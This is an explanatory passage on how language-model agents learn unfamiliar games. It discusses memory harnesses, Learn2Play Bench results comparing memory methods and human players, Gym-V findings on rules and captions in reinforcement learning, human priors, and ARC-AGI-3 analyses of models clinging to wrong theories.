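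Other harnesses let the model organise its own memory. PRO-LONG, the searchable log that Fox and colleagues also tested on NetHack, won first place in the contest's paper track. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own instructions while it plays. In earlier tests on Pokémon Red and Emerald, the system started without memories or hand-made tools and reached early and middle stages of the games.

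### When a full record beats a summary

A long record eventually has to be shortened, and a summary can lose a fact that later matters. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents should store what happened in earlier attempts at a game. Its 20 text games state the goal and list the valid actions but hide the rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard.

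An agent plays each game five times in a row, or ten times for the five hardest games. It gets a score after each attempt and may carry what it learned into the next one. The researchers measure the best score, the average score and two kinds of improvement. Learning gain is the average score of the last few attempts minus that of the first few. Learning slope is the rise per attempt of a straight line fitted to all the scores. If an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70, its best score is 70, its average is 46, its learning gain is 65 − 25 = 40 and its learning slope is 13.

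The table shows the average best score for two models with different kinds of memory.

| Method | What the agent keeps from earlier attempts | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing | 54.7 | 53.4 |
| Memory | The full record of actions and results | 63.3 | 60.9 |
| Reflexion | Short lessons from each attempt | 61.6 | 64.8 |
| ReasoningBank | Reusable lessons about how to reason | 59.9 | 60.2 |
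| EvoTest | An improved prompt and a program that extracts the game's state | 62.4 | 66.1 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Series of steps from successful attempts | 56.1 | 50.7 |

With Kimi K3, the full record did best. It led EvoTest by less than a point, but its learning gain was 16.9, compared with 1.8 for EvoTest. With Opus 5, the full record came third, behind EvoTest and Reflexion, which both had higher best scores and higher averages. ReasoningBank had the largest learning gain with that model. Keeping the full record is clearly better than keeping nothing, but whether it beats a summary depends on the model.

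Li and colleagues saw in the game logs how a summary can do harm. In the game GemForge, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an EvoTest agent added a rule to its prompt to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. The full record would have shown that the agent had tried only one of the combinations it was now avoiding. The newcomer to the key-and-door game could make the same mistake by noting "red is a wall" after a single failed push.

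Agent Workflow Memory learns only from successful attempts, and with Opus 5 it did worse than using no memory. A failure, such as the first push against the locked door, can provide important evidence.

Both models scored even higher in OpenCode, a general coding tool with access to files and a command line. Kimi K3's best score was 68.5 and Opus 5's was 74.5. The methods in the table follow preset steps for choosing actions and updating the memory, while OpenCode lets the model decide when to look up earlier results, do a calculation or check a plan. OpenCode was also cheaper to run than several of these methods. With Kimi K3, it used 56% fewer input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) than the full-record method, which resends the whole history for every action.

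Models did best in the tools their own developers had made. Opus 5 scored 81.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.3 in Codex, compared with 57.0 in OpenCode. The researchers suggest that companies train their models on these tools and adapt the tools to the models.

### The best people and the best agents

Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. The best human score in each game averaged 84.3 across the games, compared with 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. Like ARC-AGI-3's human score of 100%, the human figure combines scores from different people. It also includes only the luckiest or most skilful of more than 20 players in each game, whereas the agent's figure is an average over its trials. The five best players in each game averaged 75.1, below the agent's score.

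Agents were more consistent than people. Opus 5 in Claude Code averaged 62.3 over all its attempts, while the best human players averaged 53.5. People varied their play more, and in games that repeated exactly, their successive attempts were less alike. They also recovered more often from a bad attempt. After a drop in score, the top three players set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

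These habits suit different games. The best human players beat Opus 5.5, the best model in OpenCode, at GemForge, where players have to keep looking for better recipes. Opus 5.5 did better at RedEye, a rescue game that requires a long series of correct steps, and at Model Auditor, where agents wrote programs to infer the hidden rules and check their predictions. Some people tested less or stopped testing in later attempts at Model Auditor, so the agents' advantage there may be partly due to patience.

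### Knowing a rule and using it

In the game Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms, and each guest has taboos that make some rooms dangerous. In one attempt, Opus 5 stated the relevant taboos correctly but failed to plan ahead. It gave each guest the first safe room, which left no safe room for a later guest. On the next attempt, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

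An agent can also stop looking too soon. After several failures in GemForge, another Opus 5 run concluded that more valuable gems were impossible to make and kept repeating the recipes it knew.

An agent can remember what worked without knowing why. In ten of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the underlying rules stay the same. Li and colleagues compared these with versions in which nothing changes. Claude Sonnet 5's learning slope fell from 4.90 in the unchanging versions to 2.23 in the changing ones, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. In an office game, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning. Some weaker agents remembered a position on the menu and chose it again after the menu had changed. An agent would make the same mistake in the key-and-door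 game if it noted "press A first" and the key was on the right in the next level.

Not every model learned more slowly when the games changed. Qwen 3.8 Max's slope rose from 3.16 to 3.57. This increase may be due to chance, since most results are based on three trials per game.

### Training with and without the rules

All the models in Learn2Play Bench had fixed weights. Developers can also train a language model on games by reinforcement learning, and the text the model receives then affects whether it learns at all. *Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides 179 visual puzzles and games for models that read images. Its software can add or remove a written description of the rules, or a caption for the picture, without changing the game.

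Captions helped in every game the researchers tested, and removing the rules sometimes prevented learning altogether. Both mattered more than the choice among three reinforcement learning algorithms.

The likely reason is the problem of sparse rewards. One of the three algorithms, GRPO, has the model play the same game several times and makes the choices from its better attempts more likely. If all the attempts fail, there is nothing to prefer. Suppose a model knows nothing about the key-and-door game and makes eight attempts of five random presses. The chance that at least one of them wins is

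1 − (242/243)⁸ ≈ 0.03,

so 97% of such groups teach it nothing. If the written rules allow it to win a quarter of its attempts, about 90% of the groups contain both wins and losses.

Despite this finding, a model may still be able to learn hidden rules through training. The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* improved at three puzzles without being told their rules. But those puzzles were well known, and the agent wrote a rulebook between games, which may have substituted for the missing text. Meng and colleagues also found that training on varied tasks carried over to other kinds of task, while narrow training could make a model worse at them.

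### What people expect of a new game

People also bring prior knowledge to a new game. Someone who sees a small figure, a key and a door on a screen will probably fetch the key before experimenting. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such expectations help. They made a simple platform game with ladders, a key and a door, then redrew it in several ways and timed people as they played.

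The redrawn versions kept players from using different kinds of prior knowledge. One replaced recognisable objects with plain coloured blocks, so players couldn't tell a key from a ladder. Others hid which parts of the screen were objects, or made things that behaved alike look different. Players needed about 2 minutes for the original game and more than 20 for the hardest version. General expectations, such as that the world consists of objects and that things that look the same behave the same, were especially important.

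The key-and-door game could lose its clues in the same way. If the key and the door were two grey squares, a player would have no reason to connect either with unlocking, but could still see two objects worth touching. If every empty cell also had its own colour and pattern, the player couldn't tell the key from the floor and would have to test each cell.

The experiment also affects how to interpret comparisons between people and trained agents. An Atari agent with random initial weights starts with none of these expectations. A person who learns a game in a few minutes may not be a faster learner in every sense, because much of their learning took place before the game began.

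### What pretraining supplies

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, gives it many of the same expectations, because the text includes descriptions of keys, doors and many games. When a yellow square vanishes as the blue square enters it, a model can generate the hypothesis that the player has collected something that may open the red square. An agent needs a list of such hypotheses before it can choose an experiment by information gain.

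ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to make such knowledge less useful, but they couldn't remove it from the models, and it sometimes hindered them. ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models kept interpreting new games as old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching a key to a target, as the brick-breaking game Breakout. It based a theory of the whole game on one resemblance on the screen, then used its actions to test things that had nothing to do with ls20.

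Strong expectations also make a counterintuitive rule slower to learn. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to hard work leading to promotion and 0.05 to stealing lunch leading to it. The odds are 19 to 1 in favour of hard work. If each result is three times as likely under the lunch rule, the odds fall to 6.3 to 1 after the first result, 2.1 to 1 after the second and 0.7 to 1 after the third, when the lunch rule becomes more likely. A player who started with no preference between the two rules would favour the lunch rule after the first result.

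A model can win a level with a wrong theory of the rules and then keep using that theory. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to complete despite this mistake, and because the model learned from its own record, the win counted as evidence for the theory. The second level required pushing objects and matching their shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

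Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and sometimes described the right one, but often failed to turn it into a plan. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 recognised that the movements were mirrored, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.
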